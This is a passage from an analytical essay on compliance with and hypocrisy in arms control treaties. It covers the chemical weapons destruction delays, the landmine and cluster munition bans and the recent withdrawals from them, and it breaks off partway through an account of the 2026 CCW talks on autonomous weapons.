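The United States and Russia had both underestimated the work of destroying their chemical weapons. Some American munitions held explosives alongside the poison, which made them slow and dangerous to take apart. Russia stored its agents in large tanks without explosives, according to an expert consulted for *Russia Destroys Last Chemical Weapons* (Sanders-Zakre, 2017). But it opened its first destruction plant only in 2002 and needed foreign money, some of it American. The United States warned other members of the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2006 that it would be late,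 and Russia did so in 2010. According to the OPCW, by the end of 2011 the United States had destroyed 90 per cent of its most dangerous category of weapons and Russia 60 per cent. That left roughly 2,800 tonnes in the United States and 16,000 in Russia.

In a July 2011 statement to the OPCW's Executive Council (OPCW (2011)), Iran said that a missed deadline would be non-compliance, that members should formally recognise it, and that the matter should go to the UN Security Council. In November its ambassador, Kazem Gharib Abadi, told the annual conference that the United States had admitted to "a clear-cut case of non-compliance". Iran applied a double standard of its own in that speech. According to Arms Control Today's *Accord Reached on CWC's 2012 Deadline*, Gharib Abadi did not mention Russia, although Russia had nearly six times as much left to destroy and earlier Iranian statements had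 named both countries.

The American ambassador, Robert Mikulak, replied the next day. His statement, *U.S. Exercises the Right of Reply to Iran* (Mikulak, 2011), calls the speech a "political rant" and says that a delay is different from secretly keeping weapons, because inspectors were watching the remaining stockpile. Then, as Iran had done, he used whataboutism, accusing Iran of defying nuclear inspectors. The accusation was accurate but had no bearing on whether the United States would be late.

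Other members had been looking for a compromise for more than a year. The chair of the Executive Council, the South African ambassador Peter Goosen, worked on a text that avoided the words "violation" and "noncompliance". *CWC Parties Wrestle With 2012 Deadline*, in Arms Control Today, quotes one ambassador as saying that without a solution "the risk of endangering the system will be huge". Paul Walker, a disarmament campaigner, thought the dispute was "a tempest in a teapot", because the deadline had been arbitrary and members could do nothing about it.

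The Council approved the text by 39 votes to 1, and on 1 December the conference adopted it by 101 votes to 1, as the OPCW's *Report of the Sixteenth Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (2011) records. Iran cast the only vote against it both times. OPCW members usually decide by consensus, but their rules allow a vote, so Iran couldn't block the decision the way a single government can in the CCW.

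The decision, the OPCW's *Final Extended Deadline of 29 April 2012* (2011), attributed the delay to reasons unrelated to the late states' commitment to the treaty. It covered Libya too, which had halted destruction in 2011 because of a broken heating unit and a civil war. The late states had to:

- finish "in the shortest time possible" and pay for the work and its inspection;
- submit a plan with a completion date and the amounts each plant would destroy each year;
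- report and brief the Council at every regular session, and all members once a year;
- let Council delegations visit the plants and meet officials in the capital, and legislators if possible.

The OPCW's director-general also had to report separately on progress, using inspectors' findings, so members did not have to rely on the word of the states that were behind schedule.

Iran said the text should have recognised non-compliance, reported it to the UN, set a strict time limit and called a special conference. It lost on the first two points but got completion dates and regular reviews, though the late states chose the dates. The next day the conference approved a support network for victims of chemical weapons, which Iran had proposed in 2010, with a voluntary fund. Iran's wartime grievance thus led to something useful within the treaty.

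Sergey Batsanov, a former Soviet and Russian negotiator of the CWC, told Arms Control Today that Iran's vote seemed to have much more to do with the dispute over its nuclear programme than with chemical weapons. Iran's silence about Russia supports his view. But Iran's grievance in 2011 was probably both real and a pretext.

Russia had planned to finish destroying its declared chemical weapons by December 2015 and did so on 27 September 2017. The United States had promised to finish by September 2023 and destroyed its last declared chemical weapon that July, eleven years after the treaty's deadline.

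### Why the breach did not break the treaty

In *Train Wreck*, Koplow concludes that the United States and Russia were in "material breach" of the CWC, a serious violation that can entitle other members to suspend their own obligations. No member suspended its obligations over the delay, and none withdrew. Five more governments joined between 2012 and 2018, including Syria, Myanmar and Angola.

One reason is that both governments had announced the delay well in advance, so no leak could embarrass them as Edward Snowden's documents embarrassed Washington over hacking. The announced completion dates also let other members see whether the work was slipping and by how much, as when Russia missed its date.

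Inspection mattered even more, because a government that wanted to keep its chemical weapons would hardly destroy 90 per cent of them in front of inspectors and invite foreign diplomats to watch the rest. The delay therefore gave other members little evidence about American intentions. It showed only that the engineering was difficult and that nobody had made destruction a high enough priority.

*The OPCW's Arrangements for Missed Destruction Deadlines Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2014), a legal study, describes the 2011 decision as an informal "noncompliance procedure". Environmental treaties such as the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, have formal procedures of this kind, meant to bring a late state back into compliance without accusing it of wrongdoing. China and Japan took a similar approach when Japan missed the same 2012 deadline for destroying the chemical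 weapons its army had abandoned in China by 1945. Although China had a strong historical grievance, the two governments agreed on a joint plan and reported it to the Council.

Koplow thinks the gentle treatment was a mistake. He credits American diplomats with handling the problem skilfully but argues that the United States should have publicly admitted a breach and accepted the consequences, to show that the strongest states also have to obey treaties. He has a point, because the delay gave other governments an easy retort. In October 2017, weeks after Russia had finished, President Vladimir Putin said that the American delay "does not look proper" for a country that presents itself as a leader in stopping the spread of such weapons, according to Sanders-Zakre. In 2018 the American ambassador accused Iran of failing to declare all its chemical weapons, which Iran denied (The Iran Primer).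 In 2021 Iran was still answering American charges by pointing to the unfinished American stockpile and to American support for Iraq in the 1980s (OPCW (2021)).

The retort did not stop the members from voting in April 2021 to suspend Syria's voting rights for using gas, even though the United States still had chemical weapons to destroy. Asharq Al-Awsat reported 87 votes in favour and 15 against, with 34 abstentions. Syria, Russia, China and Iran were among those opposed, and all of them had reasons besides American conduct to oppose the suspension. Some abstainers may have resented American conduct, but no public evidence shows that this decided their votes.

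Sceptics offer the simpler explanation that the two countries had little military use for the weapons. Congress ordered the destruction of the older American stockpile in 1985, before the treaty existed, and in 1991 President George H. W. Bush promised that the United States would give up chemical weapons, even for retaliation, once a ban took effect. Koplow also thinks the remaining weapons had little military significance. On this view, other members tolerated the delay because late destruction of obsolete weapons threatened nobody, and they would have been far less patient if the owners had wanted to keep the weapons.

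The weapons' obsolescence largely explains why the two governments kept destroying them, since both wanted to be rid of them. It explains less well why other members believed the two governments. If a journalist had found that the United States was hiding a tenth of its stockpile, just as obsolete as the rest, the military threat would have been the same. But other members would have asked what else it was hiding, and Iran would probably not have been alone in objecting.

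In March 2018, less than six months after Russia celebrated the end of its declared stockpile, Britain accused it of poisoning a former spy in Salisbury with a nerve agent. More than twenty countries expelled Russian diplomats, though the quantity was tiny beside the 16,000 tonnes that members had calmly discussed in 2011. The comparison is rough, because Britain accused Russia of an attack that nearly killed people and later did kill someone, while the overdue stockpiles sat in guarded depots. The chemical case shows that members can forgive an open breach over weapons of little value, but not that they would forgive one over a weapon that armies want, such as autonomous drones.

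### Syria, Ukraine and the treaty in 2026

The CWC's worst recent problems have come from governments accused of using gas. Syria declared 1,300 tonnes of chemicals when it joined, and by the following year inspectors had verified that these were destroyed. But *Chemical Security Is National Security* (Koblentz, 2026) recounts that Bashar al-Assad's forces kept using chemical weapons. Syria was hypocritical in the strict sense, and its hypocrisy was much more damaging than that of the United States had been, because it hid weapons from inspectors and killed people with them. Syria's suspension in 2021 was the first for any member.

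Syria moved back towards compliance only after rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024 and the new authorities began to reveal hidden weapons. In July 2026 the OPCW's council restored Syria's voting rights. The decision had 67 co-sponsors, and DW says the council adopted it by consensus. In August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs that Assad had never declared, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026).

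The facts are less settled in Ukraine. *Enforcing Accountability for Violations of the Chemical Weapons Convention*, a strongly pro-Ukrainian commentary in Ammon News, cites the Ukrainian defence ministry's count of more than 10,640 Russian uses of munitions containing hazardous chemicals between February 2023 and August 2025. OPCW teams found CS, a tear gas, in samples that Ukraine had collected at the front. The CWC lets police use tear gas but forbids armies to use it as a weapon of war. The teams had no mandate to say who had used it. Russia denies the charge and accuses Ukraine in return.

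Other members have acted against Russia without waiting for a formal finding. In November 2025 Russia failed for the third time in a row to win a seat on the OPCW's council, and Ukraine won one (Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukraine elected to OPCW Executive Council for 2026-2028*). Russia had held a council seat throughout the years when it was openly late in destroying its stockpile. It lost that seat over conduct that it denies, although its invasion of Ukraine probably lost it votes too.

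The treaty now has 193 members. Only Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan remain outside, and no member has ever withdrawn. But the OPCW's head said in October 2025 that the growing number of alleged chemical attacks was "of great concern" (*Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session*, 2025). A year later Koblentz reported that the United States had halted its funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons. The halt doesn't breach the treaty, but it could slow the search for any chemical weapons Assad's forces left behind.

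## Landmines and cluster munitions: rules made without the great powers

The nuclear and chemical treaties include the strongest military powers, so their other members have had to decide what to do when those powers broke or stretched their promises. In the 1990s a group of smaller governments instead wrote one strict rule for everyone without waiting for the United States, Russia or China to accept it. The rule covered anti-personnel mines, which explode when someone steps on or near them.

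### How the mine ban left the consensus forum

The US State Department estimated that mines were killing or maiming more than 26,000 people a year in the mid-1990s. Campaigners first asked the parties to the CCW for a ban. The parties revised their protocol on mines in 1996, but India, China and other opponents used the consensus rule to keep the changes small. Holly Burkhalter, who coordinated the US Campaign to Ban Landmines, wrote around 2000 in a paper for the Institute for Policy Studies that the new protocol put virtually no effective constraint on using mines. Her judgment is a little harsh, since the protocol requires, for example, that anti-personnel mines scattered from aircraft or artillery destroy themselves, though armies may still use them.

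In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, hosted 50 governments in Ottawa and ended the meeting by inviting them back in fourteen months to sign a finished ban, as Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) recounts. Because he fixed the aim in advance, governments that disliked a ban could stay away but could not block it. In the CCW talks in Geneva, governments argue first about whether to have a treaty at all, and the least willing can stop the rest. Proposals to move negotiations on autonomous weapons out of the CCW follow Axworthy's example.

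Austria drafted the Mine Ban Treaty, and governments finished the text in Oslo in September 1997. On 3 and 4 December, 122 countries signed it, and it took effect in March 1999. Its members may "never under any circumstances" use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines. They have four years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear their land, and they may not attach reservations exempting themselves from parts of the treaty.

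Canada destroyed its own 92,551 mines in the year it asked other countries to give theirs up, so it is hard to accuse of hypocrisy. But its only land neighbour was the United States, so it gave up very little.

### The American conditions

President Clinton had been an early champion of a ban, but his diplomats largely ignored the Ottawa process until the final session in Oslo. There they presented five amendments and insisted on the whole package as the price of an American signature. Burkhalter lists them:

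- an exception for Korea;
- a waiver for American "mixed" systems, canisters that scatter anti-tank mines together with anti-personnel mines;
- an optional nine-year delay;
- a clause letting members opt out;
- permission to sign with reservations.

The Pentagon's plan for stopping a North Korean invasion relied on mines to steer tanks and soldiers into corridors where American and South Korean forces could attack them. This was a serious argument, because Seoul is only about fifty kilometres from the border, which leaves the defenders little ground to give up. But General James Hollingsworth, a former American commander in Korea, disputed that the mines were much use there.

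The other governments turned the package down, and Clinton announced that the United States would not sign. An exception for Korea would have made the ban an unequal rule, like the one in the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and other exceptions would then have been hard to refuse. Finland, for example, planned to defend its border of about 1,300 kilometres with Russia partly with mines, so it could have made nearly the same argument as the Pentagon. By refusing, the negotiators kept a rule that applied to every member everywhere, but the United States stayed outside the treaty.

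The treaty's negotiators may have lost less than it seems by refusing the United States an exception for Korea and an opt-out clause. If the United States had joined on those terms, it could not lawfully have sent mines to Ukraine in 2024, and a president who wanted to use them outside Korea would have had to leave the treaty instead of replacing a policy memo. But the opt-out clause would have made leaving easier, and the Senate, which rejected the nuclear test ban in 1999, might never have approved the mine treaty either.

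American officials in turn accused the countries that drafted the treaty of protecting their own weapons. The ban does not cover anti-tank mines or the devices that stop an enemy from lifting them. The Americans protected their anti-tank mines with small anti-personnel mines, so the treaty would have banned their method and allowed those of other armies. Campaigners replied that the treaty permits only devices that explode when someone deliberately tampers with the mine, but Burkhalter conceded that members had not yet clarified which devices qualified. The complaint had some force, because a rule that applies equally to every army can restrict some armies more than others, depending on the weapons they own.

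### Cluster munitions and the value of praise

A cluster munition opens in the air and scatters dozens or hundreds of bomblets. Many fail to explode on landing and then behave like mines. In 2006 the CCW's parties could not agree to negotiate a ban, so Norway invited willing governments to Oslo in February 2007. They adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions in Dublin in May 2008.

The United States stayed away, but this time the negotiators made some allowance for its allies. Members may fight alongside non-members that use cluster munitions. The treaty's definition of cluster munitions also leaves out weapons with fewer than ten submunitions if each one can find a single target and has safeguards against becoming a dud. German, French and Swedish firms made weapons of that kind.

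Petrova (2019), in *Naming and Praising in Humanitarian Norm Development*, found that governments joined both bans early because they wanted to be leaders, and that campaigners rewarded them with public praise. This differs from a common account of how norms spread, in which campaigners shame reluctant governments and the rest copy their peers. She argues that opposition from the great powers helped. This makes sense, since a small country gets more credit for leading without Washington than for following it. A campaign press release of September 2008, which Petrova cites, was headed "Africa Continues to Lead the Way on Cluster Bomb Ban". The campaigners also used shame, and another release that year named nine governments as trying to weaken the draft for America's sake.

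A government that shames another invites accusations of hypocrisy about its own record, a risk it can avoid by using praise instead. Praise probably works less well when joining requires a government to give up more. Many early joiners had few mines or cluster munitions, and being called a leader may not be enough to persuade a government that expects to need the weapon.

Britain is a harder case because it had used cluster munitions in Iraq in 2003. Its government wanted to keep one model, the M85, arguing that its self-destruct fuse left few duds. Researchers who examined M85 bomblets in Lebanon after the 2006 war found that about a tenth had failed. Critics could now show that the weapon did not meet the humanitarian standard the government had used to defend it. In May 2008 Prime Minister Gordon Brown gave up all of Britain's cluster munitions. In an earlier article on Britain, Petrova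 called this "rhetorical entrapment", though she also thought the government was drawn by the chance to champion the ban. Britain's reversal is close to what Elster's consistency constraint would predict.

### Conduct outside the treaties

Members have mostly kept both bans. Human Rights Watch (2026) reports no confirmed use of cluster munitions by any of the 112 parties since governments adopted that treaty. Members of the mine treaty have destroyed more than 55 million mines. This record is good evidence that members comply but weaker evidence that the bans restrained them, since many states that join a ban never wanted the weapon.

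The conduct of states outside a treaty is better evidence of its wider influence. In *Norms without the Great Powers* (2015), the political scientist Adam Bower argued that a treaty can change what counts as acceptable conduct even for states that reject it. He examined how states outside the mine ban treaty behaved and how they explained their behavior. The United States was a hard case because it had the power to ignore the treaty and had openly opposed its terms.

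Recent figures partly support this argument. By late 2026 the mine treaty had 162 members, and 35 countries remained outside it. *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (Associated Press, via ABC News, 2026) lists four non-parties whose armies had recently used anti-personnel mines: Russia, Myanmar, North Korea and Iran. The other 31 include China, India, Israel and the United States.

But most of those 31 were not fighting a war in which mines would have helped, and non-parties have laid mines when they felt threatened. After gunmen attacked India's parliament in December 2001, India and Pakistan massed troops along their border and both laid mines despite the stigma. India alone reportedly laid about two million. The American record is better evidence because the United States has been at war for most of the time the treaty has existed.

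### Three decades of American practice

According to *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026), from the 1990s until 2024 the United States made no new anti-personnel mines, exported none, and used them only in one incident, in Afghanistan in 2002. It also paid for more mine clearance than any other country. Its official policy changed repeatedly during that time.

| Year | American policy on anti-personnel mines | Practice until the next change |
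|---|---|---|
| 1998 | Clinton: join by 2006 if the Pentagon finds alternatives | One incident in Afghanistan |
| 2004 | Bush: no plan to join; self-destructing mines allowed anywhere | No known use |
| 2014 | Obama: no use outside Korea and no production | No known use |
| 2020 | Trump: commanders may use self-destructing mines in exceptional circumstances | No known use |
| 2022 | Biden: follow the treaty's main rules outside Korea | Mines sent to Ukraine in 2024 |
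| 2025 | Trump: no geographic limits; commanders decide | No confirmed use of anti-personnel mines |

Under Bush, and again after 2020, the United States behaved better than its policy required. This is the opposite of hypocrisy, and some of the best evidence that the ban influenced a state outside it. The sceptical explanation is that American forces had little use for mines in Iraq and Afghanistan, where their own patrols had to cross the ground. Burkhalter offers a partial answer from the Kosovo war of 1999, when the United States did not use its mixed mines although it badly wanted to stop Serbian tanks. But that was an air campaign with no American ground troops to protect, so the example is not decisive.

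The Pentagon also never gave up the option of using anti-personnel mines. In 2014 it disclosed an active stockpile of just over three million, according to Just Security.

The United States acted similarly on cluster munitions. Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *United States* records only one American use of them since the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an attack in Yemen in 2009. But the Pentagon kept its stocks, and a 2017 directive allowed forces to use even models that leave more than 1 per cent of their bomblets unexploded.

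### The transfers to Ukraine

American law restricts exports of cluster munitions with a dud rate above 1 per cent. In July 2023 President Biden used a provision for aid "vital to the security interests of the United States" to bypass that limit and sent them to Ukraine. Human Rights Watch (2026) counts at least seven transfers by October 2024, in quantities that Washington did not disclose. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Says Ukraine Gives Cluster Munitions Assurances*, Ukraine promised not to use the weapons in cities or on Russian territory and to record where it fired them.

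Neither government belonged to the cluster treaty, so neither broke it. But critics accused the United States of double standards, because in February 2022 the White House press secretary had said Russia's reported use of cluster munitions would potentially be a war crime. American officials answered that Ukraine was defending its own land and that Russian munitions left far more duds. Both points were reasonable, but they were arguments for exceptions, and the treaty's members had deliberately made no exception for a good cause.

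Britain, Canada and Spain, American allies that belonged to the treaty, restated their opposition to cluster munitions but did not try to stop the shipments. Frank-Walter Steinmeier, who had signed the ban for Germany in 2008, said as the country's president in July 2023 that it should not block the American decision. The allies' restraint was probably due more to the war than to any change of view about the weapon, but it left the treaty's members with less standing to criticise other suppliers.

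The mines followed in November and December 2024, and this case was worse. Biden had promised in 2022 to align American policy with the mine treaty outside Korea, and had contrasted that policy with Russia's use of mines in Ukraine. His officials called the transfers a "limited exception". The State Department's spokesman said the mines would become inert within two weeks, The Moscow Times (2024) reported. Breaking the 2022 promise was hypocrisy in the strict sense, although Biden did it openly and for a country under invasion. Ukraine did belong to the mine treaty, so it broke a binding promise by accepting the mines. The news came a few days before the treaty's review conference in Cambodia, where mine survivors protested.

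The Trump administration stopped professing the standard. On 2 December 2025, a Department of War (2025) memo cancelled Biden's policy and set interim rules. In "exceptional circumstances", commanders may order the use of mines without geographic limits, but the mines must destroy themselves within thirty days and have a backup that disables them if this fails. The memo also restates American obligations under the CCW's mines protocol. Hegseth asked for a recommendation for a permanent policy within 90 days, but the Pentagon does not seem to have published one.

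The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, doubts the safeguards, noting that the mines in stock date from 1997 or earlier and so have unpredictable failure rates. In March 2026, images from Iran appeared to show American anti-vehicle mines of the Gator system, though CBS News could not verify the images. The mine treaty does not ban anti-vehicle mines, but Gator normally scatters anti-personnel mines as well.

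The same month, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, condemned Iran for firing cluster munitions at Israel, calling them an "inherently indiscriminate type of munition". Human Rights Watch (2026) pointed out that this contradicted American policy, which still allows them. The United States was also preparing to acquire more. Mines Action Canada, drawing on the campaigners' annual survey, reports that Israel resumed production under a three-year Pentagon contract. In August 2026 the US government told Congress that it was ready to let Turkey transfer old American cluster munitions to Ukraine. Russia protested (Aris, 2026), although its own army has used cluster munitions in Ukraine since 2022.

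### The exits of 2025 and 2026

Lithuania left the cluster munitions treaty on 6 March 2025. The ICRC, the Red Cross body that promotes the laws of war, said that no state had withdrawn from a global humanitarian treaty before. The same month, the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the mine ban, and Finland's prime minister followed in April. The Baltic states' withdrawals from the mine ban took effect on 27 December, and Finland's and Poland's in early 2026.

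All five governments cited the threat from Russia. The four ministers argued that their armies needed to be free to choose any weapon that might help defend NATO's eastern border, and promised to follow the law of war in other respects. None of them cited American conduct. Their withdrawal was open refusal, since each government gave the six months' notice the treaty requires and did not claim to still follow the rule. Abramson reports that Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to make mines again.

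Some campaigners blame American behaviour for weakening the norm. Burkhalter argued around 2000, long before the transfers to Ukraine, that America's refusal to join gave "comfort and cover" to users such as Russia in Chechnya. Human Rights Watch (2026) makes a similar argument about Washington's new purchases of cluster munitions. The order of events does not rule out such an effect. Lithuania's parliament voted to leave the cluster treaty in July 2024, a year after the first American transfer, and the four ministers made their recommendation on mines about four months after the first American mines went to Ukraine.

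But governments all over the world saw the same American conduct. If it had seriously weakened the norm, some of the exits should have come from Africa, Asia or Latin America. The mine treaty had 167 members, counting Lebanon, which joined as others were leaving. Eight of them shared a land border with Russia. Five of those eight left, Ukraine announced that it was suspending the treaty, and only Norway and Russia's ally Belarus did neither. None of the other 159 members left. Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga joined in 2025 and 2026, Lebanon despite its recent war with Israel.

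The history of the countries that left supports the same conclusion. Finland and Poland joined the mine treaty only in 2012, after years of hesitation over defence. Lithuania left the cluster munitions treaty, which Estonia, Latvia, Finland and Poland had never joined. No other member has left since, and 23 of NATO's 32 members still belong, according to Human Rights Watch (2025).

American conduct may still have made it a little easier for these five governments to leave. A government that abandons a humanitarian treaty expects criticism from its allies, and their most important ally had just sent the banned weapons to Ukraine. That could have given a reluctant government a respectable excuse, but any such effect was probably small. At least 47 countries condemned Lithuania's exit from the cluster treaty anyway, according to Human Rights Watch (2025), and Lithuania then left the mine treaty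 too. The war in Ukraine had changed what these governments thought they needed, so they would probably have left even if Washington had kept to Biden's 2022 policy.

The remaining members responded mildly at their meeting in December 2025, expressing "regret" and calling the exits a setback. New Zealand, also speaking for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, complained that this response was too weak.

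### Norway

Norway also borders Russia, belongs to NATO and saw the same American transfers, but it stayed in both treaties. In Counter-IED Report's *Lithuania withdraws from Convention on Cluster Munitions*, Norway's foreign minister, Espen Barth Eide, calls Lithuania's exit regrettable and says that states must uphold their obligations even though Russia's war has changed Europe's security. The following month he defended the mine ban, arguing that abandoning it would weaken the stigma against mines and make it easier for armies elsewhere to use them.

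This counts against a simple version of the security view, in which a border with Russia is enough to make a government leave. But Norway does not face the same threat as its neighbours. Its land border with Russia is about 200 kilometres long and lies in the far north, a long way from Oslo. Vilnius, the Lithuanian capital, is about 30 kilometres from Belarus, from which Russian troops invaded Ukraine in 2022. Mines would also be less useful to Norway, whose main worries are at sea and in the air.

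Norway also had more to lose by leaving. It hosted the final talks on mines and began the process that banned cluster munitions, and its governments have spent nearly thirty years telling others that these weapons are unacceptable. If Norway began making mines, it would face heavy hypocrisy costs, in Greenhill's sense. The leadership role that Petrova found attractive to early joiners may also help to keep a government in a treaty long after the praise has stopped. Norway's case alone cannot show how much of its loyalty comes from its reputation and how much from its geography. A better test would be a leading sponsor with a long, exposed border, but neither treaty has one.

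### Ukraine's suspension

Ukraine could not leave the Mine Ban Treaty as its neighbours did, because a member that gives notice while it is fighting a war remains bound until the war ends. The rule was meant to keep armies from dropping the ban when it mattered. In July 2025 Ukraine instead told the United Nations that it was suspending the treaty. Its foreign ministry said that Russia's mass use of mines had given "an asymmetric advantage for the aggressor".

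That complaint points to a weakness in the 1997 mine ban. The treaty applied equally to every country that joined, but it could not bind a member's enemy that stayed out. When Russia invaded Ukraine, only Ukraine's army was bound by the ban, because Russia had never joined.

The other members were firmer with Ukraine than with the five that left. Their final report in December 2025 stated that the treaty "does not allow the suspension of its operation" and called on Ukraine to keep working within it. Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025) calls the suspension unlawful, and the 2026 edition found that Ukraine had been using anti-personnel mines. Under the International Court of Justice's reasoning in the Nicaragua case, the members' objection helps preserve the rule because they treated Ukraine's conduct as a breach rather than a new right. But several of the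 governments that adopted the report kept arming Ukraine.

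## What the negotiations on military AI show

There is a clear record of which states joined, stayed out of or withdrew from the mine and cluster munition treaties. Military AI has no treaty yet, so the evidence on perceived hypocrisy has to come from the non-binding texts governments have signed, their votes at the United Nations, and the reasons their diplomats give for supporting or opposing a rule.

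### Signatures on non-binding texts

A government gives up very little by signing a non-binding text, so the number of signatures roughly measures how many governments want to be seen supporting limits.

| Text | Endorsements | Notable absences |
|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration (2023) | 58 by late 2024 | China, Russia |
| REAIM summit, The Hague (2023) | About 60 | Israel, Russia |
| REAIM summit, Seoul (2024) | 61 | China, Russia |
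| REAIM summit, A Coruña (2026) | 35 of 85 countries attending | United States, China |

Delegates at A Coruña gave Reuters reasons other than hypocrisy for the sharp fall in 2026. Some governments hesitated because of tense relations between the United States and Europe, and others were uncomfortable endorsing policies more concrete than those in the Seoul text. The American refusal matched American policy at home, since Hegseth had told the Pentagon less than a month earlier that moving too slowly was the greater danger.

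Another reason for refusing to sign is a preference for negotiating at the UN. Before the summit, the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, ran five regional consultations in Seoul, Geneva, Islamabad, Nairobi and New York. Afina reports in *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* that many governments preferred to work within the UN rather than through outside initiatives such as REAIM. A government with that preference could refuse to sign without doubting anyone's sincerity.

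China's record is hard to explain by resentment alone. At The Hague, its representative, Tan Jian, warned against using AI to pursue military hegemony, a remark plainly aimed at Washington. China then endorsed the same text as the United States. It did not endorse the next two texts, though it had no obvious new reason to think Washington insincere.

### Votes in the General Assembly

Every autumn since 2023, governments have voted on a resolution about autonomous weapons in the First Committee, the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee. All UN members sit on the committee, and the full Assembly votes again some weeks later.

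| Year | Main request | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | A UN report on governments' views | 164 | 5 | 8 |
| 2024 | Consultations in New York | 161 | 3 | 13 |
| 2025 | Completed elements, "with a view to future negotiation" | 156 | 5 | 8 |
| 2026 | Negotiations on an instrument | 163 | 5 | 9 |

Supporters made up between 91 and 93 per cent of the governments recorded each year, even as the texts moved from requesting a report to requesting negotiations. The later plenary votes were similar, with the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), for example, passing by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. This stability somewhat supports the view that norms can grow out of weak promises, because governments that had voted for mild texts did not drop out when the texts became more demanding. But Assembly votes are not binding, and some governments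 may have voted yes because they expected others to block the negotiations in Geneva.

A few governments changed their votes. The United Nations recorded votes against the 2023 resolution from Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024) lists only Belarus, North Korea and Russia as opponents the following year. India now abstained, and North Korea went from abstaining to opposing. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) records five votes against in the next vote. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) lists the five opponents in October 2026 as Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States. Israel had abstained in 2023 and 2024, and the United States had neither opposed nor abstained in either year.

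The United States changed its position when its government changed. In December 2025 it also voted against a milder resolution on military AI in general, as did Russia and Israel. The General Assembly adopted the resolution by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions, according to the United Nations. The main new element was a plan for three days of informal exchanges in Geneva. Voting against such a modest step suggests that a government objects to the whole subject, and the sponsors' conduct probably has little to do with it.

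The 2024 abstentions fit the security view fairly well. The fifteen abstaining governments that Human Rights Watch lists include Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania and Ukraine, none of which had opposed or abstained in 2023. All six are close to Russia or at war with it, and four began leaving the mine ban treaty a few months later. But Norway and Finland, which also border Russia, did not abstain. Another possible reason for the abstentions is that the 2024 resolution set up talks in New York, and some governments dislike anything that competes with the CCW.

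The officers' account of Lavender appeared in April 2024, between the first two votes. Anger at such conduct does not seem to have made Israel's sharpest critics give up on rules. South Africa had accused Israel of genocide at the International Court of Justice, and Colombia broke off relations with Israel that May. Neither abstained in 2024, and both asked for a negotiating mandate in September 2026. Their grievance may even have made them more eager for a rule, since a treaty would let them hold Israel to its terms if Israel joined.

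On one resolution, the votes of three nuclear powers look hypocritical. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France pledged to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, and an American official later urged Russia and China to do the same. In 2025 the three governments that had made the pledge voted against a resolution demanding human control and oversight of AI in nuclear command systems. Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* gives the First Committee vote as 115 to 8, with 44 abstentions. Voting no did not break the pledge, because a government can keep humans in control and still object to the Assembly demanding it. But the votes made the pledge easier to doubt and gave Russia less reason to match it.

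### How the Geneva conference arrived at "elaborate"

In its consensus report of September 2026, the expert group left the next step to the CCW's Review Conference, which met from 16 to 21 November. Governments arrived with very different ideas of what that step should be.

| Proposal | Timetable | Intended result |
|---|---|---|
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | 25 days of talks in 2027 | A draft protocol that year |
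| Elmer Schialer of Peru, chair of the relevant committee | 15 days in 2027 and 15 in 2028 | A draft protocol by 2028 |
| United States | Five more years | Voluntary guidelines |
| Final decision | 2027 and 2028 | An "instrument", binding or not |

The seven governments wanted negotiators to start from the elements that everyone had accepted in September, and did not propose any particular prohibition, according to Løvold (2026), in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*. This was a sensible tactic because it gave opponents less to attack. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that support for negotiating on that basis had grown from 42 governments in September 2025 to over 70. By the middle of the conference, Stop Killer Robots had raised its own count of states supporting a binding instrument to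 98, in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Jurist describes the 98 more cautiously, as states that supported or were open to negotiating one.

Russia's first objection was about who could speak. In the week before the conference, two annual CCW meetings, one on mines and booby traps and the other on explosive remnants of war, ended without adopting their agendas. Russia would not approve them unless observer organisations spoke only at the end of the day and any state could stop them for being political. Russia was targeting the European Union, which it accused of trying to "politicise the discussion" and which has often used its speaking time to condemn the invasion of Ukraine. *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that the United States, Britain and Panama all objected to these conditions. On 16 November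 Russia blocked the conference agenda too, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Delegates continued informally, without the observers.

Russia's complaint served to delay a treaty on autonomous weapons, but it was probably more than a delaying tactic, because the two earlier meetings had nothing to do with AI. It also shows that accusing a government can lead it to obstruct the forum where the accusations are made, as Russia did when it tired of hearing about its own record. Theories of hypocrisy mostly leave out this risk because they focus on how a sponsor's bad record affects everyone else.

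Once the talks moved behind closed doors, the text weakened quickly. Løvold gives this sequence:

- By Thursday evening, delegates had bracketed every operative part of Schialer's proposal as disputed, and someone had suggested "consider and formulate" in place of "negotiate".
- On Friday afternoon a new draft offered a "framework protocol", a term that hardly anyone in the room could explain.
- Overnight this became an ordinary protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions that would presumably be a protocol, then the same instrument without that presumption.
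- At about 2:00 on Saturday the draft was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
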